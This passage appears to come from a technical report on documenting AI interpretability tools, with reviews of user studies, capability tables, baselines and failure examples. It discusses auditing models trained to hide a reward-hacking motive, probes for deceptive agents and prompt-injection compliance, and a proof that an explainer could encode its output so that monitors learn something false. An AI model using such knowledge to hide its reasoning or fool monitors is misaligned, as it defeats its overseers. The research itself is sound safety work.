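People who had the AI and the notes were more accurate than people working alone on two of the tasks. The 95% intervals for the gain were 6 to 22 points on reviews and 0 to 16 points on birds. On satellite images, where people working alone were already right about 90% of the time, the difference was not significant. But adding notes to the AI did not significantly change overall accuracy on any task, and that is the comparison a team needs when deciding whether to write them. With about 25 people in each condition of each task, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

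The notes did clearly help with two kinds of woodpecker. People who saw only the AI's answers did worse on them than people working alone, because they accepted its mistakes, but people who also saw the notes did no worse than those working alone. The two species look different enough for an amateur to tell them apart once prompted to look.

With the hotel reviews, however, people were close to guessing, and the notes made no significant difference on the weak groups. A model that is right 20% of the time on a yes-or-no question is right 80% of the time if you reverse its answer. Participants had the accuracy figure they needed to do this but apparently didn't use it. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that the notes didn't make it clear enough whether to override the AI.

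A description of a tool's failures seems to work when the reader has another way to get the answer, or a plain instruction about what to do. If a note warns that an NLA often gets names and quotations wrong, an auditor can look them up in the transcript. If it warns that statements about motive are often wrong, the auditor has little way to check them, much like the people judging reviews.

Participants who saw the notes gave the AI about the same ratings for trust and helpfulness as those who did not, so those ratings would not have revealed any of these effects. A team that tests its model card by asking readers whether they trust the tool could discard a useful description because the ratings didn't change.

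### Warnings and expressed uncertainty

General warnings can have the opposite effect, lowering trust while leaving behaviour much the same. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had 2,610 people talk to a chatbot about a real personal conflict. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to take the user's side. Three groups saw a banner above the chat throughout, and a fourth saw none. The first group's banner stated only that the chatbot was an AI. The second group's added "It may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong", and the third group's also mentioned harm to relationships and well-being.

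The plain AI label had no detectable effect. The two specific warnings lowered trust, perceived objectivity and willingness to use the chatbot again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But participants remained about as sure they had been in the right and about as willing to make amends. How right they felt changed by less than 0.1 standard deviations, which was not significant, although the intervals extend to about 0.2, so a small benefit is possible. People may also find it harder to discount flattery about themselves than a doubtful statement about a model's activations.

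Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, separately measured how often people followed right and wrong advice. Their 400 participants answered two logic questions from the LSAT, the American law school entrance test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered first alone and then again after advice from GPT-4o, which was bad about as often as it was good. One group saw the plain advice. A second also saw a disclaimer asking them to verify the information. A third saw the advice with uncertain words highlighted in red or pink, and a fourth saw the reasoning without the final answer.

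The table shows how often people followed the advice when it would have improved their answer ($r$) and when it would not ($w$). For the jars, any movement towards the advice counts as following it.

| Advice | LSAT: $r$ | LSAT: $w$ | Jars: $r$ | Jars: $w$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% | 91% | 85% |
| With disclaimer | 71% | 44% | 91% | 78% |
| Uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% | 93% | 77% |
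| Final answer withheld | 58% | 37% | 67% | 57% |

Withholding the answer on the jar task came close to the equal drop described above. People followed unhelpful advice 28 points less often and helpful advice 24 points less often. This did little harm in the experiment because about half the advice was bad. With a tool that is usually right, the same drops would have made decisions worse.

The disclaimer did better on the LSAT questions, where it widened the gap between $r$ and $w$ from 10 points to 27. It was the only intervention to significantly improve the ratio of the two (p = 0.04). That is encouraging for anyone writing a warning, but the result is fragile because it is one of 36 comparisons with the plain advice, rests on two questions, and did not recur on the jar task. Final accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups on either task. The researchers had also asked participants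 not to use outside sources, so the only way to follow the advice to verify was to think again.

The highlighting led people to rate the advice as less accurate and helpful, and themselves as less confident, but it changed their reliance on the advice the least. On the LSAT questions overall, people's confidence also rose more after they made a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one. Users' sense that they were suitably careful is therefore poor evidence that a warning worked.

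Other studies of expressed uncertainty also have mixed results. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) summarises earlier experiments with highlighted words and hedged phrasing, in which some kinds of uncertainty information helped and others did not. *Missing Pieces* (2024) also found that different ways of presenting uncertainty had different effects on trust and reliance among gig drivers using a decision aid. Position may matter less than designers hope. Todkar's *The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that a disclaimer's placement had no significant effect on how much people said it influenced them, though the study had only 52 participants.

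Most of these studies also do not measure whether users check the output by some other means, as the better NLA documents ask them to. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) sorts experiments by whether they examined scepticism, verification or reliance. It classifies a trial of the standard "ChatGPT can make mistakes" warning on medical students as examining only reliance. A warning could still be valuable without changing how often users agree with the output, if it led them to check the outputs that mattered most.

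### Data scientists with the README in hand

The best study of people using interpretability tools covers older tools for models of tabular data. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company each use one of two tools. The first, from the InterpretML package, builds a model as a sum of curves, one for each input. The second, SHAP, divides the credit for each prediction among the inputs of an existing model. Both show their results as charts.

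The participants examined a model that predicted income from census data that the researchers had altered to contain typical faults. For example, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, the average age, as a careless analyst might fill in missing values. The charts then showed a spike in predicted income at 38. Only four of the 11 participants treated the spike as suspicious. One participant said "the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense". On average, participants noticed 2.5 of the six issues in the exercise but rated their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7.

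The researchers used the tools' READMEs and examples to write a tutorial explaining the values in the charts, and each participant had a printed copy throughout. Most still expressed some confusion about what the values meant but kept using the charts. Some were reassured because the tools were public and popular, reasoning that a publicly available tool "must be doing something right". They took the release itself as evidence of quality, which is worrying for any team that publishes research code and expects users to treat it as experimental.

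Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists and gave about half of them nonsensical explanations, with the input names rearranged so that the least important inputs appeared to be the most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but as with the warning labels, the change in attitude didn't change the decision. They rated the model about as ready for deployment as the others did. They were also no more likely to mention suspicions about the data, the model or the tool, and were about as confident in the explanations themselves.

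The results show that accurate documentation, supplied directly to professionals, was not enough to prevent serious misreadings. Everyone had access to a tutorial, so the effect of the tutorials can't be measured.

People tolerate wrong explanations from other tools too. *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019) reports that a classifier's accuracy affected trust more than the fidelity of its explanations, meaning how well they reflected what the classifier did. For the most accurate classifier, the average trust rating was 2.7 whether fidelity was high or low.

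### Auditing agents

The newest evidence on SAEs and explainer models comes from AI agents that use the tools in place of people. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested whether three tools help an agent predict how likely an edit to a model's prompt is to change the model's behaviour. In one example, Gemma 3 27B misstated the range of a function called randomNum(max, min) in 26 of 30 responses. After the researchers renamed the parameters "a" and "b", it misstated the range in one of 30.

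One version of the agent saw only the transcript. Others could also call an activation oracle, an NLA or an SAE up to five times. None of the tools improved the agent's predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro replaced Claude Opus 4.8 as the agent.

The agents acted on the tools' output. Sometimes it led them to a better answer, for instance by revealing an association that the model had memorised. In other cases, it left out relevant information or misled them, and the gains and losses cancelled out. The agents couldn't tell these cases apart, so their agreement with a tool had no value.

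Part of the reason is what the outputs contain. They almost always mentioned both the behaviour and the thing that the edit would change, but the NLA's text explicitly stated that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that did change the behaviour. Agents therefore had to guess at causes from words that occurred near each other. A human auditor reading the same text could easily do the same, and a release document could warn against it in one sentence.

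It is unclear whether a sentence stating a tool's limits would help an agent, whose documentation is in effect its prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues revised the prompts by hand, and had Claude Fable 5 spend a night optimising the prompts and settings for each tool, without any improvement. This seems to be the closest anyone has come to varying the documentation of an explainer model. But they were trying to raise scores, so their work doesn't isolate the effect of stating a limit.

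The same kinds of tool have helped agents audit models that researchers had deliberately trained to hide something. The negative result is about behaviour that arose naturally. It is unclear, according to the paper reporting that result, whether success on the artificial cases carries over. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, likewise concludes that tools such as activation oracles don't yet give agents clear gains, but it relies on this line of work and adds no separate test.

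Agents also make both of the reliance errors seen in people. In *AuditBench* (2026), a benchmark of models with hidden behaviours, agents with access to a text-completion tool never called it in two-thirds of their runs. The tool reliably exposed certain behaviours when the researchers wrapped it in code that generated varied inputs automatically, but agents left to call it themselves found those behaviours in only about 15% of runs. Other agents received transcripts from Petri, an automated testing tool, and relied on them so heavily that they missed behaviours an agent without the transcripts would normally find. On one set of models, this made them perform 5 percentage points worse than agents without the tool.

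The first result bears on what a README should contain, though neither tool reads activations. If users fail because they give a good tool poor inputs, they need working examples or code that makes the sensible calls for them, and a longer list of the tool's errors won't help.

### How far the results carry over

Research on documentation has focused on the people who write it. In *Experiences with Improving the Transparency of AI Models and Services*, Hind, Houde and colleagues (2019) asked nine developers to fill in IBM's FactSheets for their own models. The developers found it hard to know what readers would need, forgot details of their own work, and worried about recording facts that might reflect badly on it. Sokol and Flach argue that listing an explanation method's validated uses will prevent misuse, a plausible proposal but not an experimental finding.

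The evidence on how an interpretability card affects its readers is therefore indirect. The finding most likely to carry over is that information about a model can increase agreement without improving judgement. Suresh and colleagues found this using videos that described training data and architecture much as a card does, and the result does not seem specific to animals or crowds. Links may have a similar effect, since *Signals, Evidence, and Context* cites an experiment in which citations increased trust even when the support was weak. A card like kitft's, which gives a reconstruction score but no error rate, could make users more confident without making them better at spotting confabulation.

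The size of the effects is much less likely to carry over. Cabrera, Bo, Ibrahim and their colleagues all put their text next to the output when people were making their decisions. A model card is on another page, and a user may have read it weeks earlier or never. The benefits in those experiments are therefore probably larger than a card would produce, and closer to what would come from a demo page such as Neuronpedia's or a notice that the software prints with each output.

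A classifier also gives only one answer, which the user can accept or reject, while an NLA explanation contains several claims. A sensible reader might accept the theme, reject the quotation and leave the motive undecided. Experiments with a single right answer can't show whether users learn from documentation to judge claims separately. In principle, documentation could help more here than with classifiers, because users can see what kind of claim they are reading, and that is a clue to how reliable it is.

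A direct test would be fairly simple for claims about the input. A team could give readers the same NLA explanations with different versions of the card, ask which claims they would act on and which they would check first, and compare the answers with the original text. The useful results would be $r$ and $w$ for each kind of claim, and the share of false claims that readers chose to check. Testing claims about a model's motives would require models deliberately trained to have known secrets, and the results might not hold for motives that nobody trained into a model on purpose.

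## Building the capability table

A capability table lists the tasks on which a team tested its tool, with the scores, baselines and conditions of each test. Unlike a general warning, it can show how often each kind of output is right. To build one, the team names the decision that the user will make, chooses a metric that tracks it, adds baselines, states the test conditions, and reports the spread of the results.

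### From a decision to a metric

An auditor who reads in an NLA explanation that a model regards its task as a test has to decide whether to take an afternoon to investigate. To decide, the auditor needs to know what share of such statements prove correct when somebody checks them. If an engineer wants a probe to stop harmful responses, software will act on the probe's score thousands of times a day with nobody looking. The engineer therefore needs to know what share of harmful responses the probe catches and what share of harmless ones it stops, both at the threshold the software will use.

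A quick check on a proposed row is to ask what a user would do differently if its number were half as large. If the share of statements that hold up fell from 60% to 30%, the auditor might follow up only on statements that recur in several explanations. Few users could answer that question for a reconstruction score, which is the only score on kitft's card.

### Why a reconstruction score is not a capability

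The fraction of variance explained, or FVE, compares two distances:

$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\text{reconstruction error}}{\text{variance of the activations}}$$

The reconstruction error is the average squared distance between an activation and the reconstructor's version of it. The variance is the average squared distance between an activation and the mean activation. If the reconstruction error were 0.15 and the variance 0.50, the FVE would be 0.70. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first scale every activation to length 1, which is probably what "nrm" means in the label on kitft's card.

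A team training an NLA needs this number because it shows whether training is working, but it is a poor guide to whether the explanations are true. The best evidence for this is an experiment on Qwen2.5-7B that compared two NLAs. Before reinforcement learning, an NLA learns from examples in which Claude reads a passage and guesses what a model would be thinking about at that point. Researchers had Claude guess as usual for the control NLA, but told it to write false statements related to the passage for the other. They then trained both NLAs for reconstruction with Anthropic's released code and ran them on 1,000 new passages. Claude Opus 4.8 split the explanations into claims and judged each one against the passage.

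When reinforcement learning began, the NLA with the false start had an FVE of 0.33, against 0.61 for the control. By the end their FVEs were almost equal, at 0.68 and 0.70, but the judge found 7.6% of the control's claims plausible and only 0.7% of the other NLA's. In the control run, the share of plausible claims fell from 21% to 7.6% while FVE rose from 0.61 to 0.70, so a team that picked the checkpoint with the best FVE would have released a less truthful tool than the one at the start of the run.

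The researchers also compared their NLAs with the one for Claude Opus 4.6, for which they give an FVE of 0.61.

| NLA | FVE | Claims that the judge accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary start | 0.70 | 7.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, false start | 0.68 | 0.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.61 | 64% about themes, 28% about entities, 24% about details |

The Opus NLA has the lowest FVE, although even its claims about details did three times as well as the better Qwen NLA's claims overall. The comparison with Opus is loose because the models, training data and judges all differ. The two Qwen NLAs differ only in their starting text, and comparing them is enough to make the point. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw a similar reversal among their own NLAs, though they note that differences between the models make it hard to interpret. Their NLA for Opus 4.6 had a lower FVE than those for two smaller Claude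 models but did best on four of five tests of what the explanations reveal.

A reconstructor can rebuild an activation from a mostly false text because much of the useful information is in the last few words of the passage. Claude nearly always quoted the final word correctly, even when told to write falsehoods. Bazzani and Mossing trained a reconstructor for Qwen3-8B on only the last 12 tokens of the text, without an explanation, and it reached an FVE of 0.64. An NLA that they trained on activations from 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. The gap between 0.64 and 0.8 is a fairer measure of what the explanation contributed than the full 0.8, and an NLA card could easily include this baseline.

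Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves a more general point. Let $V$ be the verbalizer and $R$ the reconstructor, and let $\sigma$ be a code that swaps texts one for one, for example by exchanging "rabbit" and "mouse" everywhere. If the verbalizer writes in the code and the reconstructor decodes before reading, the round trip is

$$(R \circ \sigma^{-1}) \circ (\sigma \circ V) = R \circ V$$

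The reconstruction is unchanged, so every reconstruction score stays the same, but a person who takes the text at face value now learns about a mouse. Therefore no FVE, however high, can guarantee that a reader will learn the truth. Denamganaï allows that FVE and truth may still be correlated among the NLAs that training actually produces. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues paraphrased explanations, shuffled them and translated them into French, FVE fell only a little, so secret codes seem to be a minor problem in practice. Ordinary false details are the bigger worry, and *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) describes cases in which the reconstruction depends on the wording of a claim whose content is false.

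Scores on real tasks can also fall as training continues. Bazzani and Mossing found in 12 training runs that every test score rose steeply in the first 100 steps. After that, the explanations became worse at revealing how the model solved a maths problem and when a book extract was written, even as reconstruction kept improving. Every figure in a table should therefore come from the released checkpoint.

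The share of true claims is a better metric, but it too can mislead if a team optimises for it. When Bazzani and Mossing penalised false claims throughout training, the explanations became vaguer. One source text announced a Korean-language event with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola Chicago. The NLA trained with the penalty described an "academic event or presentation announcement" in a "likely university setting", which is accurate but of little use. Applying the penalty only at the end of training avoided most of this vagueness. A row for claim accuracy should therefore report themes, entities and details separately, with the number of claims of each type, so that users can see whether a tool scores well by making few specific claims.

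### Baselines for each kind of tool

A user also needs to know how well a cheaper method would have done. The comparison depends on the tool.

| Tool | Baseline | What a similar score would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Explainer model | The same language model, given only the text | The answer was already in the transcript |
| Explainer model | The explainer, given no activation or one from another text | The explainer is guessing from the question |
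| SAE | A simple probe with the same labelled examples | The dictionary adds nothing for detection |
| SAE | An SAE for a randomly initialised model | The labels describe the text, and nothing the model learned |
| Probe | The same probe, trained on arbitrary labels | The probe can learn almost any rule |
| Probe | Test data from another source | The probe generalises (a much lower score would suggest it learned the format) |

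Explainers sometimes beat the text-only baseline. Bazzani and Mossing asked Qwen3-8B to state the age group of a blogger, the period of a book and the native language of an essay writer. They tried 32 wordings of each question, and with almost all of them Qwen answered more accurately from NLA explanations of a few of its own activations than from the text itself. The NLA had apparently recovered information that Qwen picks up but does not report. However, Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone. The NLA is therefore useful to an auditor who wants to know what Qwen has picked up about the writer, but one who only wants to know the writer's native language should give the essay to the stronger model. The table row should name the model that read the text, because the NLA may be more accurate than one model and less accurate than another.

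If a team has not run this baseline, it should at least warn users. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that a language model given the full input would probably score high on all five tests they used to track their NLAs. They use the scores to compare NLAs with each other. In a capability table without that warning, the same scores would look like evidence that an NLA beats reading the transcript.

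Denamganaï's test of the released Qwen2.5-7B NLA shows why the baseline without the right activation matters. For each of 96 conversations, a language model wrote a short true account of some aspect of it, then made up to eight false versions by changing one or two claims. A judge model read the NLA's explanation of one activation and chose the account that best matched it. The score is the share of false versions that the true account beat, so chance is 0.5.

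The judge scored 0.615, which looks like a small but real contribution from the NLA. Given the explanation of a different conversation, though, the judge still scored 0.563, because the wording of the accounts offered some clues. The right explanation closed only

$$\frac{0.615 - 0.563}{1 - 0.563} \approx 12\%$$

of the distance to a perfect score. With the transcript, the judge scored 0.999. That ceiling is partly built in, since a model reading the transcript had helped to filter the rivals, and an auditor could run an NLA on more than one activation. Even so, a user who needs to know what a conversation contained should clearly read the conversation.

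A probe is a useful extra baseline for an explainer because it can show whether information missing from an explanation was present in the activation. Denamganaï also placed misleading hints before multiple-choice questions and looked for signs that a hint had caused the model's answer. A simple probe could partly detect this from the activation, but none of the 465 NLA explanations mentioned a hint. Bazzani and Mossing, whose NLAs stopped improving on a test about hints after the first 100 training steps, suggest that activations may contain little information of this kind. On Denamganaï's task, however, the activation contained some of it, and the NLA failed to put it into words. For a fixed yes-or-no question, the probe may be the better tool. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026), in *Building Better Activation Oracles*, gave oracles extra training on narrow tasks, but the oracles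 never outperformed a simple probe.

An SAE's table should address the same doubt. If a user already has 200 labelled examples of recipes with and without chocolate, a probe trained on them might detect chocolate better than any feature in the dictionary. The SAE's advantage would be in finding concepts that nobody thought to label. The table should measure this in a separate row, such as the share of a fixed list of concepts for which the dictionary has a matching feature. The random-model baseline tests the labels. Even a network with random weights passes on information about which words are in the text, so an SAE trained on it can have features that respond to particular words and are easy to label. Researchers have run both comparisons on SAEs, so a team releasing one can copy their methods.

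To check a probe, a team can train another of the same kind on arbitrary labels assigned by word, so that "cat" always counts as positive and "fox" as negative. If the new probe learns this meaningless rule almost as well as the first learned the real one, the high score on the real labels is weak evidence of what the model represents. The other baseline is the probe's score on new data. Devbunova's first probe scored almost perfectly until the format of its test questions changed.

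### Conditions and spread

The conditions column should list every choice by the user that would change the result. For explainers, one such choice is how many activations to supply. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle why a model was about to backtrack in its reasoning. The oracle averaged 1.26 out of 5 when given only the last activation and 2.10 when given activations from the last 50 tokens. The higher score was better than the result of asking the model itself with the full text. A row that reported only one of the oracle's scores would mislead anyone who used the other setting.

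The table can also name the exact version of the target model on which the tool was tested. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) points out that a verbalizer learns to read one specific model, while an auditor will more likely have a fine-tuned copy. Early signs of transfer to such copies are good. In that paper's tests, the unchanged verbalizer gave three different answers when three copies fine-tuned with different secret words received the same prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also report good transfer but say they did not study it carefully.

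For deception probes, the type of deception matters as much as the training instructions. Natarajan and colleagues trained 2,000 probes and found that using the single best probe for all types improved the AUC, a measure of ranking quality, by only 0.032, while choosing the best probe for each type with hindsight improved it by 0.108. One average over all types would hide this difference from a user who cares about only one of them. The table should also have a row for input length. Google DeepMind's *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) introduces a new probe design largely because accuracy is hard to achieve on long inputs. It also reports that its techniques do little against attackers who adapt to the probe, which an engineer would want to see beside the accuracy figure.

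Training the same recipe more than once can produce tools of different quality. Bazzani and Mossing trained each version three times, and results on their test for silently made-up facts varied so much between runs that they refused to use it to compare versions. This variation matters most when a team says that its new version is better than the old one. For a single set of published weights, the user needs a 95% interval showing the uncertainty from the number of test items, and the variation from asking the same question twice.

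A method can also include asking the same question several times. Bauer and colleagues asked an oracle for a model's secret word, and single answers were right 46.6% of the time. They then drew ten answers for each item and kept the result only when at least eight agreed, which left 19.4% of the items, and 94.3% of those were right. Out of 1,000 items, the agreement rule would give about 183 right answers and 11 wrong ones, while single answers would give 466 right and 534 wrong. The table should have a row for each method, because a user who can check an answer in seconds may prefer single answers, while one who has to put the answer in a report will probably want the agreement rule. The rule may be harder to apply when answers are longer than a word, since somebody would have to decide what counts as agreement.

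### A row for a whole task

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran one test that comes close to a real auditor's job. The target was the model with the chocolate recipes, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that secretly exploits reward-model biases. An agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 questioned the model, used its tools and submitted a report. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA found the hidden motive in 12% to 15% of runs, without access to the training data that had implanted it, compared with less than 3% for agents that had other interpretability tools but no NLA.

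A capability table has to define what counts as "found". In this evaluation, a report succeeded if it established that the model knew of its reward-model biases as a documented phenomenon. A list of odd habits was not enough, and NLAs did not significantly increase the number of habits that agents identified. Two of the researchers marked 22 reports by hand and adjusted the grading rules until the grader, Claude Opus 4.6, agreed with them.

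About seven runs in eight still failed. If runs are independent and each succeeds 13% of the time, an auditor needs 17 of them for a 90% chance of at least one success, compared with 76 at a 3% success rate. That is a large improvement, but the auditor would then have 17 reports, of which perhaps two were right, and no grader who knew the answer. A good row in the table would also give how often a failed report named a wrong motive convincingly, which the success rate doesn't include.

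A run that finds nothing is also very weak evidence that there is nothing to find. Suppose an auditor thinks a hidden motive is as likely as not, and that the tool never suggests a motive that isn't there. After one run without a finding, the probability is still

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.87}{0.5 \times 0.87 + 0.5} \approx 47\%$$

The test conditions limit the result further. The NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model, where earlier research had located a feature for reward-model bias. NLAs reading a layer two-thirds of the way through mentioned some of the model's specific biases but never reward models. When agents could search only the pretraining data, which included documents describing the biases, searching worked well and the NLA added nothing. The NLA raised their success rate when they could search all of the training data. Anthropic calls the test a toy model of misalignment.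 The test's figures shouldn't appear as a capability of the public Qwen verbalizer, which reads a different model well past its midpoint.

### Alarms and base rates

For a probe that raises alarms, users mostly want to know how many alarms will be real. That depends on how common the problem is, which the team releasing the probe usually can't know. If $b$ is the share of cases that are harmful, $c$ the share of those that the probe catches, and $f$ the share of harmless cases that set it off, then

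$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{c\,b}{c\,b + f\,(1-b)}$$

As an illustration with invented numbers, take a probe that catches 95% of harmful cases and gives false alarms on 1% of harmless ones. In 100,000 cases it would produce:

| Harmful cases | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 95 | 999 | 9% |
| 1 in 100 | 950 | 990 | 49% |
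| 1 in 10 | 9,500 | 900 | 91% |

Every row describes the same probe. It looks excellent on a balanced benchmark, but on ordinary traffic ten of every eleven alarms are false. A probe's release document could include a table like this one, filled in using the measured $c$ and $f$, so that users can look up the row closest to their own traffic.

Many papers instead report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUROC of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. It averages over all thresholds, including many that would cause too many false alarms to be usable. *AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports a probe for deceptive agents with an AUROC of 0.979. It caught 56.8% of cases at a false-alarm rate of 2%, and only 18.9% at 1%. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) tested a probe meant to predict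 whether an agent would obey malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. The probe's AUROC was 0.92, but it caught none of the 38 positive cases at a threshold fixed in advance for 5% false alarms. A few harmless cases with very high scores are enough to cause this, because the threshold has to be above the scores of almost all harmless cases.

Gao's test was demanding. It grouped ten attempts at each task, and its 38 positive cases were slightly below the minimum Gao had set. On two other benchmarks, monitors that combined activations with visible text caught 64% and 72% of cases at the 5% setting, which could make them well worth using. But a user could not have predicted those rates from the monitors' AUROCs of 0.957 and 0.935, and the monitor with the lower AUROC caught a larger share of cases.

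False-alarm rates also shift on new data, often for the worse. Thresholds that Gao set for 10% false alarms produced 18.7% to 20.0% on the test set. For the invented probe above, at a base rate of 1 in 1,000, doubling the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2% would cut the share of alarms that are real from 9% to less than 5%. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) set one probe's threshold for 5% on validation data, kept it fixed, and measured rates from 2.5% to 19.3% depending on where the data came from. In *Beyond AUROC* (2026), thresholds set for 5% on curated prompts produced higher rates on real users' requests for 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model. Thresholds set on one collection of real requests worked better on another, though they still didn't match the target exactly. Engineers should therefore set the threshold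 on their own traffic if they can, and a release can help by including the code to do it.

They will need enough harmless examples. To be 95% confident that a threshold keeps false alarms below a rate $\alpha$, Gao gives the minimum number of independent harmless cases as

$$m \ge \frac{\log 0.05}{\log(1-\alpha)}$$

That comes to 59 for a 5% rate and 299 for 1%. These minimums apply only to setting a threshold and don't guarantee how many harmful cases the probe will catch. The unit also matters, because a row that gives a rate "per response" will make the workload look far too small to a user who reviews whole tasks. If a probe checks an agent ten times during one harmless task, with an independent 5% chance of a false alarm each time, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40%.

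The same questions apply to an NLA when another model turns its explanations into a yes-or-no answer. In Bazzani and Mossing's test for made-up facts, about 1% of explanations of honest transcripts wrongly suggested fabrication. That rate is low for an auditor reading a few suspicious transcripts, but across many ordinary ones, false leads could easily outnumber real ones.

### A filled-in table

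The released Qwen2.5-7B NLA now has enough published results for a basic capability table. In the table below, the FVE comes from kitft's card and all the other measurements come from Denamganaï's test. Denamganaï used one activation and one explanation per item, with a language model in place of a human reader, so the scores could differ for a person who reads several explanations together. The share of the gap closed was about twice as large for the released Gemma 3 12B NLA, which is a reason to give each released model its own table.

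Two rows have no result, and an auditor may look for them first. Leaving them out would let users assume that figures for other NLAs apply. For instance, the 7.6% from the robustness experiment was measured on an NLA trained on a fifth as many documents. An empty row also shows the releasing team which test to run next.

| What the user wants to know | Test | Result | Baselines | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
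| How much of the activation does the text capture? (Not a measure of truth) | FVE | 0.752 | Average activation: 0. Last few words of the text alone: not measured | Training data, half chats and half web text |
| Which conversation is this activation from? | Pick the true account over accounts of eight other conversations; chance is 0.5 | 0.857 | Transcript: 0.970. Explanation of another conversation: 0.5 or slightly less | 96 chats, one activation near the end of each |
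| Are specific statements about the conversation reliable? | Pick the true account over rivals with one or two altered claims; chance is 0.5 | 0.615, closing 12% of the gap (95% interval 4.5% to 19.1%) | Transcript: 0.999. Explanation of another conversation: 0.563 | Same 96 chats |
| Does that result survive rewording? | Same, with the true account paraphrased | 0.591, closing 12.5% of the gap (5.0% to 20.0%) | Transcript: 0.965. Explanation of another conversation: 0.533 | Same 96 chats |
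| Did a hint cause the model's answer? | Pick the true cause over the false one | No gain for the judge model; 0 of 465 explanations mention a hint | Probe on the activation: AUROC of 0.73 and 0.72 on two question sets | Multiple-choice questions, no written reasoning, one activation just before the answer |
| What share of its statements is true? | None | Not measured | None | None |
| Can it reveal a hidden motive? | None | Not measured | None | None |

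## Choosing and presenting failure examples

A capability table can show how often a tool is wrong, but users also need to know what its mistakes look like. A failure example shows a real output that was wrong, empty or misleading, so that users can recognise the same failure in their own output. To do that, it has to include the input, the tool's complete output, the correct answer, and some sign of trouble that users could notice without knowing the correct answer.

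A failure example can easily mislead readers about how to spot invented details. Anthropic's announcement of NLAs uses an explanation of a couplet about a carrot that mentioned a white jacket. Anyone can see that the couplet has no jacket in it, so readers may conclude that invented details stand out. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give a better example, in which an explanation named a Korean chronicle that wasn't in the passage. A passage about Korean historical records could easily have mentioned it, so readers learn to check names against the passage even when they fit.

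Explainer models fail in four ways: they give false specifics, give answers too vague to be wrong, leave out something the activation contains, or reach the right answer in the wrong way. Much of the evidence comes from *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, which describes tests that Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda ran on the released Qwen3 oracles in March 2026.

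### False specifics

A false specific is a definite but wrong detail, such as a name, a number or a quotation. Jakkli and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B arithmetic problems to answer without written reasoning, and asked the oracle to predict each answer before the model produced it. The oracle gave 10 and 12 for every problem, including two whose answers were 138 and −8,369. The correct numbers may have ranked high among the oracle's other candidates, but the testers did not rigorously check this.

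A user who asks about one problem and gets "12" has no reason to doubt it. The failure is visible only when several problems get the same answer, so a release should show such problems side by side. This also teaches users an easy check, which is to ask the same question about an unrelated input and distrust an answer that stays the same.

Users can spot some false specifics from a single output. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, quote a text that identifies Jonn Hart as the stage name of Di'Jonn Grizzell. An NLA for Qwen2.5-7B correctly conveyed that the text was about somebody's real name, but gave the name as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell in the same explanation. A user without the text could still notice that three names for one person can't all be right.

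Lek and colleagues also found that between 76% and 93% of claims from the four NLAs that Anthropic released either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. The worst figure, 92.6%, is for the Qwen verbalizer. It belongs in the capability table above, in the row on true statements, which is marked as not measured. The figure only approximates the share of false statements, because a correct claim about the model's plans could also lack support in the text.

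### Answers too vague to be wrong

Jakkli and colleagues also questioned the oracle at 77 points in 33 pieces of reasoning, on subjects from geometry to logic puzzles. Claude Opus judged 49.4% of the answers to be vague or generic. Such answers can suggest that the oracle has captured the gist of a problem without giving users anything to act on or refute.

*Faithful Activation Verbalization* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the difference between false and vague explanations with a sentence that gives the date of the 54th Directors Guild of America Awards and names Carl Reiner as host. An explainer might get the date or the host wrong, or it might report only that an award ceremony took place, which is true of thousands of other texts. Users can test their own output for vagueness by asking how many other inputs the same explanation would fit.

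Teams need to count vague answers as failures. Otherwise, a tool will seem to improve as its answers become less informative, as happened when Bazzani and Mossing penalised an NLA for false claims throughout training. When they applied the penalty more briefly, they told the judge to give almost no credit for true but uninformative statements. A team could use the same rule to label its own examples.

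### Silence about what is there

Omissions are the hardest failures to illustrate because the output alone doesn't show them. An example also needs separate evidence that the activation held the missing information.

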